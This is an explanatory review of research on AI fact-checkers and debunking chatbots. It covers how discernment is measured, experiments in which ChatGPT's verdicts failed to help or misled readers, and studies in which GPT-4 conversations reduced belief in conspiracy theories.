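# AI fact-checkers: their effect on discernment and the partisan split in trust

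## What fact checks are for and how discernment is measured

AI fact-checking is the use of a large language model (LLM) to judge whether a claim is true. An LLM is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and answers in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on LLMs. People often use general chatbots that were not designed for fact-checking, so the term "AI fact-checker" covers any LLM that someone asks for a verdict of true, false or unsure. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether these verdicts help people tell true news from false, and whether Democrats and Republicans respond to them alike. Most of the methods come from earlier research that asked the same questions about human fact-checkers.

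### The work of professional fact-checkers

A fact-checking article lays out the evidence for why a claim is false. FactCheck.org and PolitiFact developed the format, according to *Combatting rumors around the French election*. The writers, often journalists, use primary sources to check politicians' statements and widely circulated claims. The International Fact-Checking Network at the Poynter Institute sets standards for the field. Its code requires members to disclose their methods, funding, ownership and correction policies, and to document each check in enough detail for others to replicate the finding, according to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Readers can therefore, in principle, follow the sources themselves instead of trusting the fact-checker. But many treat a warning label as a quick cue and look no further, according to earlier studies cited in *On the Effectiveness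 of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026).

Fact-checking is slow, and a claim that took a minute to invent can take days to refute. Many fact-checking organizations tag their articles with ClaimReview so that search engines can find them. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted about 38,000 tagged articles worldwide in the first five months of 2025, or roughly 250 a day, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. Some checkers don't use the tag, so the real figure is higher, but it is still tiny compared with the number of posts on a single large platform. Because checking is so slow, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, thought it almost certain that only a small fraction of misinformation would ever carry a warning.

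Fact-checking capacity is also shrinking a little. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on notes that users write and that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). PolitiFact (2026) reported that 30 fact-checking outlets stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 opened.

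Even finished fact checks tend not to reach the people who read the articles they examine. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, cites web-browsing data from the weeks before the 2016 US election. Fact-checkers had examined some of the articles on untrustworthy sites, and 3% of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact check.

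Automation is therefore appealing, but a working system has to spot a claim, find evidence, weigh it and justify the conclusion. Programs built before the LLM era mostly failed on claims far from their training data. LLMs seemed better in nearly every respect. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, list what made them promising at the time: broad knowledge, good results in early tests of checking claims and rating news outlets, and the ability to write a convincing justification and then discuss it in several languages. An LLM also answers when somebody is wondering about a claim, which might help with the problem of fact checks missing their audience. These strengths didn't establish whether people would believe the right things after reading the answers, and testing that required a measure.

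### The discernment formula

The obvious way to test a fact check is to show people false headlines and see whether they believe them less afterwards. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, explain why this is a poor test. A person who has stopped believing anything will pass it. They recommend showing a mix of true and false items and measuring discernment:

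discernment = share of true items believed − share of false items believed

The same formula works for sharing, with "would share" in place of "believed", and for rating scales, with average ratings in place of shares.

In an invented example, a group believes 60% of the true headlines it sees and 30% of the false ones before any intervention. Intervention A attaches accurate labels to particular false headlines. Intervention B shows a banner warning readers to be suspicious of the news.

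| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Intervention A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Intervention B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

In a study that used only false headlines, A and B would look equally good, since both cut false belief by 10 points. But A improves discernment by 10 points and B doesn't improve it, because B makes people more doubtful without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. When Guay and colleagues re-analysed seven studies, they found real interventions that lowered belief in false headlines without changing discernment.

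Intervention B may well do more harm than good. True news is far more common than false news on social media, so suppose a feed holds 90 true items and 10 false ones. Intervention A removes one false belief, while Intervention B removes that same false belief and nine true ones. The plain formula doesn't capture this harm because it weights the two shares equally. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers might reasonably give true items more weight, provided they commit to the weights in advance.

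### How to read the experiments

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to see headlines with fact checks (the treatment group) or the same headlines without them (the control group). Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap in discernment too large to be luck must come from the fact checks. Some studies instead have each person rate a headline before and after seeing a fact check, so that each person serves as their own control.

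Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This stops them from trying ten analyses and reporting only the one that worked. They may depart from the plan if they disclose the change. Pennycook and colleagues, for instance, registered a simple comparison of averages but later learned that this method could introduce bias. They switched to a regression and reported that the original analysis gave qualitatively the same result.

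Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size called Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average treated person scores higher than about 69% of the control group.

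Even without help, people rate true news as more accurate than false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that this effect was very large (*d* = 1.12). Participants were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (*d* = 0.32), which suggests that fact-checkers of any kind can help more by confirming accurate stories than by debunking fabricated ones.

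Discernment scores can miss partisan bias. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones when they favour her own side, but 40% and 10% when they favour the other side. Her discernment is 30 points in both cases, although she is plainly partisan. Pfänder and Altay found a similar pattern. They detected no effect of political slant on discernment, but readers were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other side (*d* = 0.78). Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, therefore separate three things: the ability to tell true from false, a general reluctance to believe, and a greater readiness to believe claims that suit one's own side. An intervention can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, some online games that train players to resist misinformation seem, on re-analysis, to have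 made players more reluctant to believe news in general without changing their ability to tell true from false.

### The record of human fact checks

Brendan Nyhan has written that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that backfire effects, in which a correction strengthens a false belief, are "extremely rare in practice". He cites a large replication effort that found none. For some years, however, the best-known finding about corrections was that they backfire. It came from a 2010 article by Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who had run five experiments with undergraduates. In two of them, people inclined to hold a false belief held it more strongly after reading a correction. News coverage presented this as true of people in general.

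*Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 effects from 20,963 people and found that political fact checks had a modest average effect (*d* = 0.29). If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact check held more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who saw none. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially weakened the effect.

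In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact checks raised belief discernment by 18 points (*d* = 0.50), while ChatGPT fact checks brought no such gain. Almost all of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, which rose by nearly 16 points. This fits Pfänder and Altay's results, which suggest that belief in true headlines has room to improve.

The largest body of evidence on distrust is a set of 21 experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand with 14,133 Americans. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarizes the results. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% relative to the control group, and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These figures cover only false headlines, so they don't by themselves show a gain in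 discernment. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for Republicans who knew most about the news, reasoned most analytically and had the best web skills, so simple ignorance of what fact-checkers do is unlikely to explain it.

He and colleagues find the evidence on party differences in the effect of fact checks, as distinct from trust in them, mostly reassuring. Most studies find that ideology has little or no influence on the effect. Some find a difference, including survey experiments in which labels from Facebook and pre-Musk Twitter worked less well on Republicans. Even in those studies, people in both parties generally moved in the right direction. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings had roughly twice as much effect on false headlines that suited the reader's politics as on those that didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea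 that people simply refuse unwelcome corrections. The effect may have been larger partly because readers had believed those headlines more to begin with.

Corrections are better at changing beliefs at first than at keeping them changed. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose immediately after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but Nyhan notes that it had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. A correction typically comes once, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the claim.

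### Wrong labels and missing labels

Fact checks have two known side effects, one from errors and one from gaps.

The tainted truth effect occurs when a mistaken warning lowers belief in accurate news. The idea comes from research on eyewitness memory, in which people who heard that a report contained errors also rejected some of its correct details. Fact checks are useful because they persuade readers, but readers usually can't tell a wrong warning from a right one, so a wrong one persuades them just as well.

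The implied truth effect concerns headlines without warnings. Pennycook and colleagues used a model of rational belief to show that a missing warning should count as weak evidence of truth. In an invented example, 50 of 100 headlines are true, and a reader thinks that fact-checkers have examined a random half of the 100, never err, and label only the falsehoods. The reader would then expect 25 false headlines to carry a warning, leaving 75 unlabelled headlines, of which 50 are true. The reader should therefore give an unlabelled headline a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%.

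People do seem to reason this way. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, with 5,271 participants, putting a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines lowered the tagged headlines' average accuracy rating from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating for untagged false headlines rose to 0.229, a small increase, but about a quarter the size of the drop. In the second study, 1,568 people said what they would share, and the label was blunter, the word FALSE stamped in red. Participants would share 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines were stamped. When some were stamped, they would share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

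The remedy is to label the true items too. In the invented example, if 25 true headlines also carried a TRUE stamp, 50 headlines would remain unlabelled, and the share of them that are true would return to 50%. When the second study added TRUE stamps, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

For human fact-checkers, this remedy means spending scarce hours on accurate stories. An LLM could check every story, including the true ones, at little cost. The risk is tainted truth, because a system that checks everything and gets some of it wrong will discredit accurate news on the same scale.

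### Two expectations about a machine as messenger

Would people accept a verdict from a machine as readily as one from a journalist? Communication research offers two rival answers.

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective because it has no career, party or grudge. If people rely on this shortcut, AI fact checks should narrow the partisan gap, especially among those who think journalists are biased. Some evidence supports this. DeVerna and colleagues cite several studies in which people saw AI as objective, and He and colleagues describe an experiment in which warnings from a generic AI system (not an LLM) worked better than those from other sources among people with low trust in news organizations. Martel and Rand also suggest that some people accept fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. An on-demand chatbot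 might avoid that complaint because the user chooses what to check.

The other answer, from research on source credibility, is that people weigh a message by who sends it and discount senders they place on the opposing side. A chatbot's maker may have publicly known political views. Even a chatbot with no slant may seem slanted, because partisans tend to regard even balanced coverage as hostile to them (the hostile media effect). On this view, AI fact-checkers lose their advantage once people associate them with a political side, and their verdicts should then split the public much as journalists' verdicts have.

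Older findings on whether a label's source matters are mixed, according to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), which cites a 2020 experiment in which fact-checkers' labels reduced the sharing of false stories more than labels from AI, the news media or the public. Lee (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, found in an experiment with 216 people that openly partisan human checkers still corrected false beliefs and caused no backfire, which counts against strong partisan discounting. Conservatives responded especially well when a liberal checker debunked a falsehood that favoured liberals, perhaps because a source that speaks against its own side is hard to accuse of bias. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate partisan discount.

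Both expectations could also be partly right if people complain about a source but still believe it. In *Perceiving Fact-Checks as Biased but Nevertheless Persuaded?*, Chae, Lee and Song set out to test whether this happens with fact checks from partisan media. Some participants in Martel and Rand's experiments seem to have responded this way, since they distrusted fact-checkers but still followed their labels. A poll showing that Republicans or Democrats distrust a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how its verdicts affect their beliefs.

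## ChatGPT fact checks that did not improve discernment, 2023–2024

The first large test of ChatGPT as a fact-checker used answers the chatbot gave in January 2023, less than two months after its release. DeVerna and colleagues published the results in *PNAS* in December 2024. The paper's title says that AI fact checks "can decrease headline discernment", which was clearly true only for certain headlines. On average, discernment didn't measurably change. Much of the trouble was that ChatGPT couldn't confirm true news.

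### Forty headlines, four conditions

The researchers took 40 real political headlines from an earlier project. The 20 false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and the 20 true ones came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News. Half the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. For each headline, they opened a new ChatGPT session, wrote that they had seen the claim that day, and asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They asked once and kept a screenshot of the answer. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5 at the time and couldn't search the web.

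The 2,159 participants roughly matched the US population on age, gender, race, education and party. About half of them judged whether each headline was accurate. The others said whether they would share it. The researchers kept these groups apart because a question about accuracy can change what people say they would share. Each group had four conditions:

- a control condition with headlines only
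- a "forced" condition, with ChatGPT's answer under every headline
- an "optional" condition, with a button that revealed the answer
- a condition with fact checks by humans

Three of the researchers read ChatGPT's answers and sorted them into verdicts:

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "unsure" | Verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

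ChatGPT was good at spotting false stories but weaker on true ones, four of which it called false. Readers have more to gain from a fact check when the news is true. If "unsure" counts as a miss, ChatGPT got 21 of the 40 stories right.

### What happened to discernment

The table below gives each condition's change in discernment compared with the control group, in percentage points. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

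| Condition | Believing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.5 (−10.0 to +0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to +3.1) |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to +2.9) |
| Human fact checks | +18.1 (+12.0 to +24.0) | +9.0 (+4.9 to +13.3) |

The 4.5-point drop is compatible with either a moderate loss or no effect, so it does not establish that ChatGPT's fact checks reduced discernment on average. For the forced condition, the interval nearly rules out a worthwhile gain in belief discernment. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted an improvement when they preregistered the study.

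DeVerna and colleagues found significant harms when they compared the forced and control conditions separately for each kind of verdict. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, an example of the tainted truth effect. Belief in the two false headlines that received an unsure verdict rose by 9.12 points, and willingness to share them rose by almost 10 points. The one benefit was that people became 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT labeled true. The researchers hadn't preregistered this breakdown, and some of the categories are tiny, so the exact effect sizes are less reliable than the overall averages.

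The team found minimal evidence that the fact checks' effects depended on whether a headline favored the reader's party or on the reader's attitude to AI. The party analysis concerns the slant of the headlines, so it doesn't establish whether Democrats and Republicans trusted ChatGPT equally in 2023.

### Where the 4.5 points came from

DeVerna and colleagues don't break down the average loss, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The 12.75-point drop on four headlines, a fifth of the true ones, lowers belief in true headlines overall by about 2.6 points, and the 9.12-point rise on two headlines, a tenth of the false ones, raises belief in false headlines overall by about 0.9 points. Together, these changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point average loss.

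It is tempting to stop there and blame nearly everything on the wrong and unsure verdicts. But the paper's supplement has estimates for all five combinations of headline and verdict, from a regression that adjusts for age and education. Weighting each estimate by its number of headlines gives a messier account:

| Headlines and verdict | Number | Change in belief | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
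| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 40 | | −4.5 |

The biggest single loss comes from the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false, which people believed slightly more often in the forced condition. This 2.9-point rise is probably noise, since its standard error is 3.0 points in the model that allows for each person having judged 40 headlines. The rise is significant in a follow-up comparison in the supplement, but apparently because that comparison treats some 19,500 answers as independent. The researchers left the result out of their main text because the raw averages didn't support it.

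ChatGPT correctly judged 18 headlines to be false, but even on the more favorable reading, its verdicts did not lower belief in them. The human fact checks lowered belief in false headlines by only about two and a half points. Most of the gap between the human checks and ChatGPT therefore comes from the true headlines, of which the human checks confirmed all 20 and ChatGPT confirmed three.

### Why the opt-in results aren't causal

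In the optional condition, ChatGPT's corrections appear to have backfired. Participants who clicked to see ChatGPT's answer were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

But participants chose which fact checks to open. They may have clicked to confirm headlines they found plausible and skipped those they found absurd. About half of the participants opened nearly all of the fact checks (37 of 40 on average), while the rest opened seven or eight. Comparing clickers with non-clickers therefore largely means comparing two groups of people who may have differed in how readily they believe and share things before they saw any fact check.

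In the forced condition, where people saw all of ChatGPT's answers, belief in these headlines rose by 2.9 points, if at all, so selection rather than reading the answers must account for most of the 29-point difference. The two conditions do agree on true headlines that ChatGPT called false. Clickers were 17 points less likely to believe them, close to the 13-point drop in the forced condition, so the verdict probably did change minds in that case.

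In the opt-in data, many people asked for a verdict, got a correct one and still believed the false headline. Matthew DeVerna told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that people "may be ignoring accurate fact-checking information" after choosing to view it. If so, the optional fact checks were useless to those people rather than making them more gullible.

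### How well the result holds up

The 2023 result may not hold for newer models, because it came from GPT-3.5, which DeVerna was already calling "now outdated" in January 2025. The test was also unfair in one respect, since the true headlines were more recent than the false ones and the model was less likely to have seen them in training. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". In principle, search largely addresses it. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3 and that models did better when they could retrieve relevant material. He et al. (2026) found that search-enabled chatbots did help people, and they suspect that ChatGPT didn't help in 2023 partly because it lacked search. They also point out that their own headlines were all recent, and that their participants could talk to a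 live chatbot instead of reading a screenshot.

So the figure of three confirmations in 20 applies only to one older model. The readers' reaction to a wrong verdict is harder to dismiss, because newer models can still be wrong. Better verdicts alone also might not have improved discernment much in the 2023 experiment. If GPT-3.5 had judged all 40 headlines correctly, and each correct verdict had moved belief as much as the correct ones actually did, belief in true headlines would have risen by 4.8 points and belief in false ones by 2.9, improving discernment by about two points. This estimate is shaky because it rests on three confirmed headlines and a rise that may be noise, but it weakly suggests that the wording and format of the answers were part of the problem.

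The researchers also used a single prompt and took one answer per headline, so another wording might have produced different verdicts. They later tested alternative prompts, including some that forced ChatGPT to choose between true and false, but overall accuracy didn't improve. It is unknown whether real users would have asked in a similar way.

If the paper's main result were shortened to "humans beat AI", I'd expect readers to misread the comparison with human fact checks more than any other part.

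The human and ChatGPT conditions differed in more than who did the checking. Participants in the ChatGPT conditions knew that the answers came from ChatGPT, whereas the others were told only that they would see fact-checking information. The human fact checks were always correct, opened with a flat statement that the claim was true or false, and indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers added the human condition at the request of reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the rest, so participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the control group. In the belief group, the analysis excluded 67% of people in the human condition and 63% in the control condition because they failed an attention check. The 18-point gain is good evidence that clear, correct fact checks work, but it can't establish that people prefer a human source.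 Testing that would require showing people identical text under two different labels.

Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT's verdict was "unsure". Readers may have taken "unsure" as a hint of truth, since ChatGPT called 22 headlines false and its unsure answers often began with words like "It is possible that". That inference would usually have been right, because 13 of the 15 unsure verdicts concerned true headlines. But belief in those 13 headlines rose by only about one point, and it should have risen more if readers generally took "unsure" as a hint of truth. Only two false headlines received unsure verdicts, so the 9-point rise may owe more to something peculiar about those two stories. DeVerna and colleagues note that the rise also conflicts with earlier research, in which people took uncertain fact checks to mean "false".

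### When people follow a wrong explanation

ChatGPT's wrong verdicts influenced people more than its correct ones in that experiment. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem with harder claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023 and gave it ten Wikipedia passages per claim, which raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool each other. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each.

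| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

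Neither remedy clearly worked. Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to be misled when ChatGPT was wrong, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, because GPT-3.5 could write a decent argument for a false claim. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly reduce the errors, and it eliminated the time the explanation had saved.

"Over-reliance" is a slightly misleading name for this, because participants' difficulty was in telling good explanations from bad ones. They accepted 87% of the right verdicts and 65% of the wrong ones. If they had copied every verdict, they would have scored 78% instead of 74%. The figures also suggest that participants do better with explanations than with passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A more accurate model therefore makes deference more accurate on average,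 but no safer in the cases where the model is wrong.

In other settings, people tend to keep their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to DeVerna and colleagues' headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Perhaps Si and colleagues' crowdworkers behaved differently because they faced obscure trivia and had no opinion to defend. Political headlines probably fall in between, since people have views about politics but seldom know whether a particular story is true.

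A more promising approach is to show people evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on claims about which the AI assistant was relatively unsure. When the assistant's hidden judgment was correct, human raters who saw only its evidence and search results were right 79% of the time, up from 71% without help. When its judgment was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, against 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. No other form of assistance in the experiment improved accuracy in the first case without detectable harm in the second. Consistent with this, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations by an LLM helped people check AI answers faster but were associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors.

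### Judging without the AI

An AI fact-checker would be more valuable if people also learned from it how to check claims. Three recent studies tested whether they do by taking the AI away, and none found a lasting gain in skill.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged some news items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21 points during the discussions. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline came from fabricated items. The researchers suggest that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for that is weak, because there was no comparison group without AI and boredom or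 fatigue could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help that day, is a cleaner measure of skill, and it fell by a statistically insignificant 6.8 points. The study does give good reason to doubt that people were getting better at detecting misinformation.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with a control group, which began in October 2024 and included about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The misinformation consisted of real photographs with false captions. A chatbot running on Llama 3.1 asked participants questions about the picture, the source and the evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end. The immediate gain in discernment was tiny, at 0.07 points on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.10). A week later it had gone, because the chatbot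 group's score had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the control group.

The evidence that the benefit faded is much stronger than the evidence that the chatbot did lasting damage. Jaidka and colleagues interpret some of the country results as signs that the chatbot left people worse off. In India, for instance, scores also fell on claims the chatbot had never discussed. But the pooled decline wasn't significant at the usual threshold, the American results showed no consistent pattern, and with so many subgroups, a few striking results are likely by chance.

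*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) found far larger gains, but they also faded. The experiment tested a fact-checking system of the same name, which runs on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and retrieves evidence from the web. Some participants got a finished verdict with sources, and others explored the evidence step by step without one. Both groups judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% in a control group that read unrelated news. Ten days later, without the system, their accuracy on the same claims had dropped to about 58%, still above the control group's 49%. On claims that were new to everyone, the two groups scored 61% and 59% and the control group scored 61%, so exploring the evidence had taught people no more than reading the verdict.

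A fourth group searched the web without Althea's help. They scored 73% at first and 77% on the new claims ten days later, which suggests that doing the work yourself builds the skill. This would be an important result if it held up, but the researchers recruited this group later rather than assigning people to it at random, and only 46% came back for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. The most diligent people may have been the ones who returned. It is also strange that they did better without search than with it. A fairer test would randomly assign people to search for themselves or use the AI, and find a way to keep both groups until the end.

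## Conversations that lower belief in conspiracy theories, 2024–2026

ChatGPT's fact checks in the 2023 experiment gave every reader the same short answer. A year later, an LLM argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory and answered each person's own reasons for believing it. This approach had much better results, even though the beliefs looked far harder to shift.

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret, malevolent work of powerful people. Psychologists have often argued that people believe such theories to satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging, in which case facts alone should do little to change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier rebuttals had used the wrong facts. Believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe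 the same theory because of different evidence, so a general rebuttal often fails to address the evidence that convinced a particular believer.

### How a debunking conversation works

A debunking conversation is a chat in which an LLM argues against a false belief using the person's own stated reasons. The 2024 experiments took place inside an online survey of paid American participants. They used GPT-4 Turbo, without web search, and went as follows:

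1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, and then the evidence or experiences that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single sentence.
3. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.
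4. The survey randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking conversation and the rest to a chat about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.
5. For the debunking conversation, GPT-4 Turbo received the theory, the person's reasons and their rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give the theory up. Three rounds of messages followed, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
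6. The participant rated the same sentence again.

The unrelated chat is needed as a control because people who give a very high rating the first time tend to give a slightly lower one the second time, whatever happens in between.

### Results for 2,190 believers

In the first experiment, in January 2024, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, in February and March, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level in both. In January, 27.4% of the people who had the debunking conversation ended up below 50 on the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters still rated their theory at 50 or above, so the typical participant became less sure of the theory without rejecting it.

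Cohen's *d* was 1.15 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second, compared with 0.29 for political fact checks in Walter and colleagues' review. This comparison overstates the conversations' relative effect because their *d* was calculated using the standard deviation of ratings before the conversation. That standard deviation was small, since only people with ratings of 50 or above were eligible. In a later experiment with the same design, it was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after. Dividing by the average of these two values would reduce the 2024 effects to roughly 0.8 and 0.6, which are still large for an eight-minute conversation.

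The researchers surveyed the January participants again after ten days and after two months. Among people who had the debunking conversation, belief had not changed significantly since it ended. About a third of the sample missed the two-month survey, but their initial beliefs were much the same as those of the people who stayed. When the researchers assumed that people who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

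The conversations also slightly lowered belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Average agreement with a list of popular conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later.

The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world (5.8 points, with an interval from just above zero to 11.4) and among people with little trust in institutions or in generative AI. A later analysis of three experiments with 2,594 people found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

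### What drives the effect

People might change their minds because the LLM gives them good evidence, because they defer to a machine that they take to be neutral, or because a patient and friendly conversation lowers their guard. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to separate these by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had eight arms, 1,290 believers and a GPT-4 model:

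| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
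| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and argument clearly weakened the effect. In that arm, GPT-4 still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to consider the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other arms. For example, someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave might learn that a rod along its top edge held it out.

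An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported that conversations without facts had no effect on belief. The November 2026 version reports a small effect, but this experiment had no unrelated chat for comparison. In the follow-up experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, so the true effect of a conversation without facts may be nearer 2 points than 4.

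The similar results in the other seven arms are good evidence that a friendly tone, long replies and a neutral-seeming AI aren't essential, but any of them might still add a few points. Most arms had about 130 to 160 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. The ban on facts also removed other things, such as sources and precise detail.

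Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the deference explanation more directly in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory or some other unfounded belief, and told some that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Belief fell in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, went further and concluded that chatbots work on health theories despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

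These results count against the machine heuristic, the assumption that people believe a machine because it is impartial. They don't show that the source never matters, because an AI tool and a human expert are both fairly respectable sources. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that warning people that a chatbot is biased against their party makes it less persuasive.

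### Conversation compared with static text

The follow-up experiment in *Just the Facts* tested whether the facts need to be delivered in a conversation, using the newer GPT-5.2 with 903 people. A full debunking conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message responding to the person's own reasons lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for the small fall in the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to just over 100%, so the back-and-forth may help a little.

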